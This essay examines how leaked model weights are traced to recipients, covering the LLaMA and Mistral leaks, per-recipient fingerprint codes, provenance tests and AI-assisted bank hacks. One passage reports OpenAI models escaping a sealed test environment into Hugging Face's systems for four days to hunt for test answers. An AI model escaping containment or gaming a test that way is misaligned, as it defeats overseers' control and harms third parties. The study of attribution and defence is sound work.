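About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent, the small file that starts a BitTorrent download, on the message board 4chan. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's page for the LLaMA code, supposedly to save bandwidth, and included the link to Meta's application form. Copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests.

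The magazine also reported that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code" in the leaked model, which Meta had put there to catch leakers. If so, Meta had marked each recipient's weights. But a first-hand account suggests that the code may simply have been the download link Meta had sent the leaker. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, published the transcript of an interview he gave to The Verge on 6 March 2023. He had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and found the link in one of the files that had already arrived. It still worked, and he used it to download LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second.

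The identifying trace was therefore in a separate file that the leaker had apparently included by accident. The weights could also have carried a mark, but the magazine offers no evidence of one, and the link would explain its report. The link is less reliable for tracing, because anybody could have removed it by deleting one small file before sharing the rest, whereas a mark in the weights travels with every copy.

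Presser thought Meta could find the leaker by going through the links it had issued until one matched. He was guessing at Meta's procedure from outside, but the guess is reasonable. If Meta gave each recipient a different link and kept a list, a single match would narrow the suspects to one name without any calculations about versions and dates.

The match would identify the person to whom Meta sent the link. That person may not have posted the torrent, since a thief who had broken into their email would have had the same link. Downloads after the leak would also have confused the record. Presser publicized the leaker's link, and strangers used it to download LLaMA from Meta's servers until Meta shut it off within two hours. If Meta logged downloads by link, the log would show one researcher repeatedly downloading the model from many different network addresses, including Presser's.

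No recipient appears to have been publicly identified as the source, even though this leaker left a better clue than most would. The magazine noted that Meta had taken no visible action against the leaker in the first few days. Meta may have found the person and dealt with the matter privately, or matched the link to someone whose account had been hacked. It may also have decided that suing a researcher would bring more bad publicity and would not get the model back.

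Meta told Reuters on 6 March that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers (Nellis, 2023, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*).

Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and violations of privacy. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Hawley's office, says that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern* quotes the senators' complaint that Meta had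 distributed the model in an "unrestrained and permissive manner".

A download record lets a developer shift some of the blame for a leak to the recipient who caused it, but the senators held Meta responsible for choosing a form of release in which one careless or dishonest recipient could leak the model. They may have criticized Meta's vetting too harshly. Meta did review applicants, and stricter credential checks wouldn't necessarily have excluded a genuine researcher who thought everyone should have the model.

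VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month, it covered reports that Meta was preparing to make LLaMA available for commercial use. Meta responded to the leak of its restricted release by loosening the restrictions on the next one.

### The record as a target

A record that links thousands of verified names to a powerful model is worth stealing. A competitor could use it to learn which companies are building on the model, and a fraudster could use it to write convincing emails to people who had just applied for access. Model hubs are sometimes hacked, and both the developer and the hub have to protect the record.

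Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during a test of their hacking ability. Forlini (2026) gives these dates in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* and explains that the models were meant to be in a sealed environment. They were looking for the test answers, which they expected to find on the hub.

Hugging Face published its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

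Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. The only customer records it read were operational metadata about search queries on the hub's dataset server. Hugging Face does not list access requests, identity details or download logs among the data reached, so the incident is not an example of a stolen download record.

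The intrusion is still a warning about where developers keep download records. The intruder spent four days in and around the company's systems looking for test answers. A thief looking for names would have searched elsewhere, and it is unknown whether they would have found any.

An intruder who can change the log, not just read it, could delete the record of their own download or add a false one under somebody else's name. A chain of hashes, with the latest hash held by an outside auditor, would reveal changes to old entries. It wouldn't expose new downloads made with stolen tokens, because the hub would log those normally under the token owners' names.

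The intrusion also shows that an investigator can know in detail what an intruder did without knowing who it was. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and could reconstruct them in detail, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI's staff noticed signs in their own systems the following weekend, Forlini writes, citing Reuters, and the company announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

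Developers can make a theft of their records less damaging by storing identities and downloads separately. The download log would contain only a random number for each recipient, and a second system, perhaps at another company, would hold the matching name. A thief would have to break into both systems to learn who had downloaded what. An investigator would also need cooperation from the operators of both systems, and couldn't identify a recipient if either had deleted its records.

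## Marking each recipient's copy so that a leaked file can be traced

When every recipient gets an identical file, even a complete download record can only narrow the source of a leak to the people who downloaded it. Hiding a different mark in the weights of each recipient's copy is meant to show whose copy leaked.

Researchers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" both for a mark unique to each recipient's copy and for a simpler mark that is identical in every copy and proves only who made the model. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes the usual version of the simpler mark. The owner trains the model to give particular replies to secret questions, and later puts those questions to a service that may be running the model in breach of its licence. If the replies match, the owner can claim the model. This wouldn't help identify the recipient who leaked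 it, because every copy gives the same replies.

The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) defines model watermarking as a way to verify ownership, so a company that calls its model watermarked may be unable to tell one copy from another. Even a mark that identifies the recipient may not survive changes to the file. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying a recipient and surviving modification as separate capabilities.

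### From a codeword to a name

The developer assigns Marta a codeword, a string of digits that no other recipient has, and stores it with her entry in the download record. It then has to hide the codeword in her copy of the model.

The developer can mark a copy by changing the weights directly. In a simple version, it sets aside a group of weights for each binary digit of the recipient's ID and chooses a secret pattern of tiny increases and decreases for that group. Suppose four weights are 0.520, −0.310, 0.080 and 0.770, and the pattern is up, down, up, down. To encode a 1, the developer applies the pattern, so the recipient gets 0.521, −0.311, 0.081 and 0.769. To encode a 0, it applies the reverse. To read the digit from a leaked copy, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and checks whether the differences more closely resemble the pattern or its reverse. Further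 training moves all the weights a little, so four would be too few to rely on, but with thousands of weights per digit, the pattern can still be detectable.

The other way is to train Marta's copy to give unusual replies to secret prompts, which differ for each recipient. The developer can then test a suspect copy by sending it the prompts over the internet, without access to its weights. This training takes more work than adding small numbers to the weights, and it must not change the model's other answers.

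The mark can occupy a very small part of the file. *EmbTracker* (2026) deals with federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model through a central server. Before sending out each copy, the server replaces the list of numbers that represents one trigger word with a version specific to the recipient.

After delivery, Marta uses her copy like any other. If the developer later finds a leaked file that nobody has altered, it can identify the recipient by looking up the file's hash in the record, because each recipient's copy now has its own hash. If somebody has changed the file, the hash no longer matches, so the developer reads the digits of the mark and searches the record for the matching codeword.

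### Fourteen bits, until recipients compare copies

Each additional binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible codewords. Thirteen bits give 8,192 codewords and fourteen give 16,384, so fourteen are enough to tell 10,000 recipients apart. The developer might add a few more bits in case it misreads one.

Fourteen bits are not enough if recipients collude. Suppose the codewords are only four bits long, and Marta has 0011 and Jonas has 0101. They compare their files and find that the second and third positions differ, so they can use either version at each. If they choose the 1 both times, their combined file carries 0111, which happens to be Aisha's codeword, and the developer accuses her.

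Cryptographers first worked on this problem for films and pay television. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the example of a distributor that sends a film to reviewers before its release. The distributor assigns each reviewer a codeword and hides one letter of it in each of several scenes. Two dishonest reviewers can compare their copies and choose either version of any scene that differs. They can't find the mark in a scene that is the same in both copies, so they leave that scene unchanged.

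A good code makes it possible to identify at least one colluder from whatever the group had to leave unchanged, with very little risk of accusing anyone else. It can't guarantee identifying the whole group, because the colluders could leak one member's copy unaltered.

### The Boneh-Shaw code

Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes for this setting in the 1990s. Their basic code for four recipients, with blocks of three bits, looks like this:

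| Recipient | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Jonas | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| Aisha | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| Pavel | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The developer shuffles the nine positions into a secret order, the same for everyone, before embedding them. If a leaked copy has a 1 in block A, Marta took part, because the other three all have 0 there and could not have found those positions by comparing files. By the same reasoning, a 0 in block C means Pavel took part.

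The shuffle makes it possible to identify leakers in the middle. Suppose Marta, Aisha and Pavel collude without Jonas. Each of them has the same bits in block A as in block B, so they can't tell which positions belong to which block. Whatever they do, the two blocks should have roughly the same share of 1s. If block B has far more 1s than block A, Jonas must have been involved. Three bits are too few to judge a share, so real blocks are much longer.

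The drawback is the code's length, which grows with the cube of the number of recipients, according to Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*. For 10,000 recipients, the cube alone is a trillion, which is more than the number of weights in most models. Boneh and Shaw also had a shorter code for cases where the number of colluders is limited, and its length grows with the fourth power of that number.

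### Tardos's code

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the fourth power to a square, and proved that no code could improve on this by more than a constant factor. If c is the largest number of colluders the developer wants to guard against, and ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient, the number of bits is:

m = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number

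With five colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation, the codeword needs 100 × 5² × 14 = 35,000 bits, where 14 is the natural logarithm of 1,000,000 (13.8) rounded up. That is 2,500 times as many bits as when nobody colludes. Blayer and Tassa, who restate the code in full, say that Tardos chose the constant of 100 himself.

To build the code, the developer picks a secret probability p for each position by drawing a random angle r between just above 0 and just below 90 degrees and setting p = sin² r. This makes values of p near 0 and 1 more common than values in the middle. Each recipient then gets a 1 at that position with probability p and a 0 otherwise.

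When a copy leaks, the developer scores every recipient, using only the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1−p)/p) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(p/(1−p)). If p is 0.1, few recipients have a 1, so a recipient with a 1 gains 3 points and one with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0 at that position, and also zero over the whole codeword. The colluders' scores rise because the leaked bits came from their copies. The developer accuses anyone who scores more than 20 × c × 14, which is 1,400 for five colluders.

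An innocent person is very unlikely to reach a score of 1,400 by luck. Even if all 35,000 positions count, the standard deviation of an innocent score is about 187, so 1,400 is roughly 7.5 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-million score is less than five standard deviations above average. The bell curve is only an approximation here, but it suggests that Tardos's constant is larger than necessary.

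Blayer and Tassa proved that codewords about a quarter as long as Tardos's would do, which brings 35,000 bits down to roughly 9,000. In their simulations, codewords could be at least 16 times shorter than Tardos's, or about 2,200 bits. Other researchers have improved the scoring. In *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, Laarhoven (2014) derived scoring rules that provably reach the theoretical limit on code length as the number of colluders grows very large, including one that works whatever strategy the colluders use.

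Blayer and Tassa shorten the code partly by accepting a higher risk that the colluders escape. Tardos's code makes that risk even smaller than the risk of accusing an innocent person. They argue that it should be much larger, because a false accusation is worse than a missed pirate. In one of their examples, the code fails to identify any of the colluders three times out of four. They reason that pirates leak repeatedly, so the distributor would expect to catch one after four leaks. This reasoning suits films better than model weights, because someone who leaks a model needs to do it only once.

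The one-in-a-million figure also applies to each innocent recipient separately. With 10,000 recipients, the chance that at least one of them is falsely accused can be as high as 1 in 100. To keep the risk for the whole group at one in a million, the developer must set ε at one in ten billion, and the codeword grows to 100 × 25 × 24 = 60,000 bits.

If more people collude than the developer planned for, they may all escape identification, but Tardos's bound on false accusations still holds because it applies to a group of any size.

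Existing methods for marking models hold far fewer than 35,000 bits, although an 8-billion-parameter model seems to have plenty of room, with more than 200,000 weights for each bit. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the capacity of these methods may be too small for codes of this kind. It proposes marking image generators so that a combination of two copies does not work, which would deter colluders but not identify them.

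### Experiments on neural networks

DeepMarks (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) was an early system for putting a separate mark in each user's copy of a neural network. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) lists it among the methods that often require compute-intensive retraining for every copy. Early marks were also vulnerable to collusion between recipients. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) tested an ordinary trained-response mark by averaging the weights of pairs of copies. The mark worked perfectly in the separate copies but did not survive the averaging.

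In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) aimed to fit far more secret prompts into one model than earlier schemes, which had embedded up to about 100. Earlier schemes that used normal English prompts with random replies noticeably damaged the model beyond 256 prompts, because the training forced it to say things it would otherwise almost never say.

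Nasery and colleagues chose replies that were unusual but still made sense. They gave the model the start of an English sentence, ranked the possible next words by probability, and set aside the most likely ones, which together accounted for 80% of the probability. They then picked one of the next three at random and trained the model to reply with it. During training, they also repeatedly pulled the weights back towards those of the original model and mixed in some of its ordinary text.

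This method added 24,576 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, without a significant drop in the model's average score on six standard tests. The choice of replies made a large difference. With 1,024 prompts, the model scored 61.1 with the new replies and 55.8 with random ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. After this, 77% of 1,024 prompts with the new replies still worked, compared with 9% of those with random replies. With 8,192 prompts, more than 60% still worked. A developer could tolerate this loss because not every prompt needs to work.

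To identify recipients, Nasery and colleagues assign each prompt to a random selection of copies. Their main test used 2,048 copies and 2,048 prompts, and each prompt had a 24.3% chance of being assigned to any given copy. Each copy therefore has about 498 prompts, and any two copies share about 121. The developer runs all the prompts on a suspect model and, for each expected reply, adds a point to every copy that has that prompt. If the suspect is one of the copies, that copy scores about 498 and each of the others scores about 121.

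Three colluders who compare their copies' answers can spot a prompt that is marked in only one or two of the copies, because the answers differ. But about 29 prompts are marked in all three copies, and the comparison doesn't expose these because the answers agree. Even if the colluders suppress every other marked reply, each of them scores about 29, while a typical innocent recipient scores about 7. In the experiments, the developer almost always identified at least one of the three once there were more than 2,048 prompts.

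Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of prompts that Nasery and colleagues can prove is enough to catch K colluders grows with 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹, which is 648 for three colluders and 500,000 for five. They don't expect large groups in practice, because a service that runs five models for every answer pays five times as much. That argument doesn't cover people who combine their files into a single model before leaking it, since they only have to combine them once. The experiments also didn't test collusion together with fine-tuning, which Nasery and colleagues leave to future work.

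### Assembling a marked copy in seconds

Liu and colleagues tested their method against colluders who merge their files, and they also avoided retraining the model for each recipient. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. It makes small changes to earlier parts of the model. When a secret trigger appears in a prompt, these changes push the router towards an expert it would otherwise rarely choose.

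The codeword has 16 positions with four possible symbols in each, which gives about 4.3 billion codewords. The developer trains one set of changes for every symbol at every position, or 64 sets. To make Marta's copy, it picks the 16 sets that spell her codeword and adds them to the weights. Training all 64 took 1.3 hours for one model and 2.1 hours for another on a single A100, a data-centre chip. Assembling a copy took 0.6 and 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer.

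The developer can read the codeword by watching which experts the router picks, or by comparing the leaked weights with the private original. Both methods identified every copy in tests with up to 10,000 recipients on five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. When the researchers could see only the text of a model's answers, they still recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full.

On average, marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy across tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. Liu and colleagues call this loss negligible, but some models lost more. The programming score of Moonlight, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 55.8 to 49.9, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's reading score fell from 45.7 to 38.3. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 improved at reading. A developer would probably want to test its own model before sending marked copies to paying customers.

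The marks survived most changes that left the model useful. After fine-tuning, the researchers could still read at least 98% of the codeword positions from the router's choices, although they fine-tuned for only 300 steps with two examples each. Comparing the weights recovered at least 95% of positions after quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), except in some cases where quantisation had made the model useless. Another kind of change made the router's choices a less reliable way to read the codeword while doing little harm to the model, but comparing the weights still recovered the full codeword.

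To simulate collusion, the researchers averaged the weights of up to 100 copies. The table gives the largest group of colluders from which they could identify at least one member in every trial.

| Codeword | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 100 | 20 | 8 |
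| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The second codeword holds only 32 bits, yet it was enough to identify five colluders among 10,000 recipients, a task for which Tardos's formula gives a length of tens of thousands of bits. A short codeword is enough because averaging the copies leaves more information than picking one version or the other. If two of five colluders have a given symbol, the leaked weights contain that symbol's changes at two fifths of their normal strength, and the developer can measure that fraction.

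The shortest codeword, with eight positions, fails with 10,000 recipients because too many groups leave the same fractions, and the method identifies nobody when the evidence fits more than one group. Two colluders can produce ten results at a position with four symbols, or 100 million over eight positions. But 10,000 recipients form about 50 million pairs, and because the developer assigns the symbols at random, many pairs share a result. With 16 positions there are 10 quadrillion results, so two pairs are much less likely to share one.

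These results apply only to plain averaging, whereas Tardos's guarantee covers every way of choosing between the colluders' versions. A developer who expects colluders to combine their copies in other ways therefore can't assume that 32 bits are enough. There is also less evidence about merging a marked copy with a different model, which is a common and often innocent practice.

### The Mistral leak

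Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and somebody posted the link on 4chan the same day. People soon noticed that the model was unusually good and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the community's first tests.

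Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports. Mensch said the leaked file was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

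Mensch didn't say whether the watermark led Mistral to the leaker, whether each customer's copy had a different mark, or whether anyone had read the mark in the leaked file. The watermark could have been a kind that only proves ownership. Mistral could also have found the leaker without it, since it would have had few customers to ask and one of them may have admitted the leak.

Even a separate mark for each customer could have identified only the customer. A mark could have shown that an employee, rather than a hacker, was responsible only if Mistral had marked each employee's copy separately. Mensch must therefore have had other information, perhaps from the customer's investigation.

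In *Might consider attribution*, the Hugging Face thread that Mensch started under the leaked model, one user asked whether the leaker had quantised the model to avoid the watermark. Another replied that the file was a quantised version Mistral had shared with some partners. Neither gave a source. Mensch asked for credit, not for the file's removal, and the model was still on the site when VentureBeat published its article.

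The case shows that a company had put some kind of watermark on weights it gave to early customers and publicly traced a leak to one of those customers. The case isn't evidence that a per-recipient mark has ever identified a leaker.

### Delivering 10,000 different files

A model hub normally stores one copy of a model and sends it to everyone. It can also keep temporary copies on servers near its users so that popular files download quickly. If each recipient's file is marked, a temporary copy made for one recipient can't be reused for another.

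A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Storing a separate copy for each of 10,000 recipients would take 160 terabytes, or 1,600 terabytes for a model with 80 billion parameters. The developer can avoid most of this storage by assembling each copy on request and deleting it after the download, since the copy can be rebuilt from its codeword.

Marking only part of the model can also reduce the data that must be prepared separately for each recipient. Liu and colleagues leave the experts and routers unchanged, so a developer using their method could send those parts from shared storage and produce only the rest individually. If the marked part were 5% of a 16-gigabyte model, each recipient would need 0.8 gigabytes of unique data. An ordinary gated repository gives every approved user the same files, so the developer would need its own delivery system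 or a hub willing to build one.

Recipients of marked copies can no longer compare their files. Normally, a developer can publish one hash that anyone can use to check that their download is complete and has not been tampered with. With marked copies, the developer has to give each recipient a separate hash. Two laboratories using nominally the same model may also get slightly different results. In Liu and colleagues' examples, marked and unmarked copies answer ordinary questions in different words, though mostly with the same content.

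Marking each recipient's copy works only if the developer doesn't also release an unmarked version. Liu and colleagues assume that the original weights stay secret, because anyone who had them wouldn't need a marked copy. Per-recipient marks therefore suit only a restricted release.

### What an accusation would need

Suppose the developer reads Marta's codeword in a leaked file. The developer has 10,000 recipients and uses a code with a one-in-a-million chance of accusing each innocent one. As before, it assumes a 20% chance that the leak came from an employee or an intruder. If the code always catches a guilty recipient, it will lead to a correct accusation in 80% of leaks and a false one in at most about 1%, so an accusation is about 99% likely to be right. The longer code keeps the risk of accusing anyone innocent in the whole group at one in a million, so false matches barely affect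 the calculation.

This is far stronger evidence than versions and dates provide, but the error rate comes from a theorem, and it holds only if the developer built the code correctly and reads the leaked bits as the theorem assumes. Experiments can't confirm a rate that small, since even 10,000 correct readings in a row would be compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 3,300. The developer should at least set the threshold for an accusation before the leak, as Liu and colleagues do, so that nobody can lower it to fit a suspect.

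Marta may also suspect that the developer made the leaked file. In Liu and colleagues' method, the developer keeps the original model, the trained sets of changes and the list of codewords. An employee with access to all three could build an exact replica of Marta's copy in a few seconds and post it. Depositing a hash of the codeword list with an outside auditor would prove that nobody had reassigned the codewords after the leak. To rule out a replica, the developer would also have to show who had been able to assemble copies and when they had done so.

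An independent examiner could repeat the reading on the leaked file and on several files from other sources, without knowing which was which. *EmbTracker* has a certification authority take part in the test alongside the server. The examiner needs to see the secrets, which can make them less useful. Nasery and colleagues advise developers to assume that a secret prompt becomes public once they use it as evidence, because people running other leaked copies can then block it. A developer with thousands of prompts can reveal some and save the rest for the next leak.

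If the examiner agrees, the developer has good evidence that the leaked file came from Marta's copy. That may be enough to justify refusing her the next model. To claim damages from her, the developer would also have to address whether the file leaked through the shared server or the contractor, and the weights contain no trace of either.

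## From a harmful use back to a downloader

An investigator who has a leaked file can search it for a mark. The police looking for the fraud ring in the earlier example have only messages and bank accounts, so they must work back from those to a model, a particular copy of it, that copy's recipient and finally the person who used it.

### From the harm to a model

The police first need evidence that the ring used AI. A 60-word scam message can read the same whether a person or a model wrote it. After a hack, there may be no text to examine, only damaged systems and a log of network connections.

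A company that hosts its own model can watermark the text it generates. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that OpenAI is adding an invisible watermark to ChatGPT text in the European Union, and that OpenAI says the watermark doesn't identify the user. Many text watermarks slightly change how the software picks each word. Someone who runs downloaded weights can use software that skips this step.

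The host also has usage logs, because every request passes through its servers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-language operators wanted help with malware, phishing and stealing passwords. OpenAI could see their requests and banned the accounts.

A model on private hardware sends nothing back to its developer, so the developer has no logs of its use. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had set up models with Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which are programs for running models on one's own computer. Such a program may save conversations on the user's disk. The police can read them after seizing the computer, but by then they have already identified a suspect. If the user rents a server instead, the cloud company knows who paid for it but normally keeps no record of the prompts.

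### From a model to its family

Suppose the police discover that the fraud ring runs its altered model behind a chat website. They can send the model questions, and several research groups have developed tests that use the answers to work out which original model it came from.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its possible parent random prompts whose next word is hard to guess, and count how often both continue with the same token (a word or part of a word). Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also compare the suspect with a set of control models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, they conclude that it derives from that parent.

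They tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much bigger models that worry governments most.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes instead, much as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils give the same odd wrong answer. They collect multiple-choice questions that the original model confidently gets wrong, whatever order the options are in, and prefer questions that an unrelated model answers differently. In one example with 40 such questions, a fine-tuned relative matched the original's answer on 39, while an unrelated model matched it on 10. With 40 random questions, the counts were closer, at 32 and 21.

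Across 770 pairs of models, this test found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones. That is accurate enough to check one suspected parent, but much less reliable for searching among many. If the police compare the website's model with 200 possible parents, one of which is the real one, they have about an 88% chance of matching the real parent but can also expect about two false matches. Each match then has only about a 31% chance of being right, so they need other evidence to choose between them.

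Neither test was designed for a suspect who tries to evade it. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody changes the model's answers to avoid detection, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that someone could do so by adding noise. A fraud ring that has read about these tests might try this, though a company that quietly reuses a competitor's model may not bother.

*modelDNA* (2026) compares the weights themselves. It produced no false positives on a set of models generated for testing, but its benchmark of real models contained only 13 derived ones, too few to measure a small error rate. The police would also need the weights file, which they could then search for a per-recipient mark.

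A model can also be identified when its developer is hiding its name. On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that offers access to many companies' models, with no developer named. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) first used Ox Alpha's advertised limits on input and output length to narrow the platform's catalogue from 422 models to 6 candidates. Xi then sent the same prompts to Ox Alpha and the candidates and compared how many tokens each service counted.

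Model families divide text into tokens differently, so token counts for the same prompt can reveal that two models share a family. Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's for both short and long prompts, which suggested that the two models divided text the same way and that Ox Alpha added 75 tokens of hidden instructions. Three unrelated models also seemed to match on short prompts, and only the longer prompts ruled them out. Ox Alpha was revealed to be GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August.

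This identification was correct and made in advance, but one success doesn't establish an error rate. The token counts fitted GLM-5.2 equally well, and Xi had to rely on the advertised limits to choose the version. Xi's method allows the answer "cannot attribute", which seems sensible, since another model on Xi's list had stayed anonymous for more than eight months.

These tests can identify a model or its family, but not who downloaded it, because every copy of GLM-5.3 would give the same result. Investigators also need a model they can query or a file they can open. They can't run the tests on the messages the pensioners received, because they didn't choose the prompts that produced those messages.

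### From a copy to a person

The police can trace the model to one copy and its recipient only if the file carries a mark unique to that recipient. They still have to connect the recipient to the fraud through the recipient's computer or payments, or through a witness.

In the cases that have become public, investigators started from documents or files that the people involved had produced, instead of following this route.

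### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's Llama to build a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Reuters learned of it from the researchers' academic papers. Llama's licence prohibits military use. Özcan and colleagues cite the case to show how hard such terms are to enforce.

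The reporters did not need to trace anything, because the paper on ChatBIT named its authors, their institutions and the model they had started from. A download record could have added only whether any of them had got the weights from Meta. If one had, Meta could have shown that this person had accepted the licence. That would matter in a lawsuit, but an American company has little prospect of enforcing such a claim against a Chinese military institute. If none of the authors were in the record, they might have used a colleague's copy or one from another website.

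An identity check before the download might have done more than the record could do afterwards. If one of the researchers had applied under the Academy's name, Meta could have refused. An applicant who gave only a civilian university would have been much harder to spot. The case is also unusual because academics want credit for their work and so publish it. A military laboratory that publishes nothing wouldn't have been noticed this way.

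### The South Korean bank attacks

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from South Korean banks and other financial firms. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the thefts affected at least 68,000 people and seven or more institutions. The attacker used ARTEX, a free program that directs a language model to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so each user has to connect one.

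The American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), CrowdStrike's analysts linked the attacks to one IP address, where they found a running copy of ARTEX and a folder that anyone could open over the internet. A document in the folder included a second address, in Hong Kong. The server there had more open folders, containing ARTEX settings and the saved history of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

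In one session, the user asked for a CV as a security researcher and gave personal details, including an age of 26, an education and a home city in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks these details are probably the attacker's, but it can't confirm the link, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026). CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" only that the attacker is probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about it, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

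A download record for the model probably wouldn't have helped identify the attacker. The attacker's settings show that ARTEX mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while some of the Claude Code sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that the attacker likely reached DeepSeek through a reseller of API access. If so, the attacker never downloaded the weights, and even a strict identity check on downloads would not have recorded their name. The reseller's payment and usage records would be far more useful. Xi cites an audit of unofficial API services in which 45.83% of model identity checks failed, so the model name in the settings may also be wrong.

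A download record for ARTEX itself might have been more useful. The program was freely available on the software site GitHub. If its developer had verified each user and kept a list, the police could have checked whether the person described in the CV was on it.

Avis argues that an identity register would have been no more useful for finding the attacker than the open folders were. This seems right about finding a suspect, but CrowdStrike still hasn't confirmed who the attacker is, and a verified name on one of the AI accounts might have settled the question. This supports checking the identities of hosted-model customers, but it doesn't show that identity checks on weight downloads would have helped.

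Similar carelessness exposed two other campaigns. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes an open folder, found in June 2026, that contained the attackers' scripts and logs, along with source code stolen from victims. In October, the group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, and its server sometimes exposed its tools and records of what its AI agents had done (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, 2026).

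These cases probably make tracing look easier than it is, because researchers can't write about attackers who didn't leave their folders exposed. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) covers a broader set of cases. South Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected hacks from overseas since 2024, and investigators have identified the attackers in only two. In both cases they identified a ransomware group, which falls short of identifying its members.

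### Multiplying the probabilities

For a download record to deter misuse, someone considering it must face a real chance of punishment because of the record. That chance is a product of four probabilities:

P = r × i × t × p

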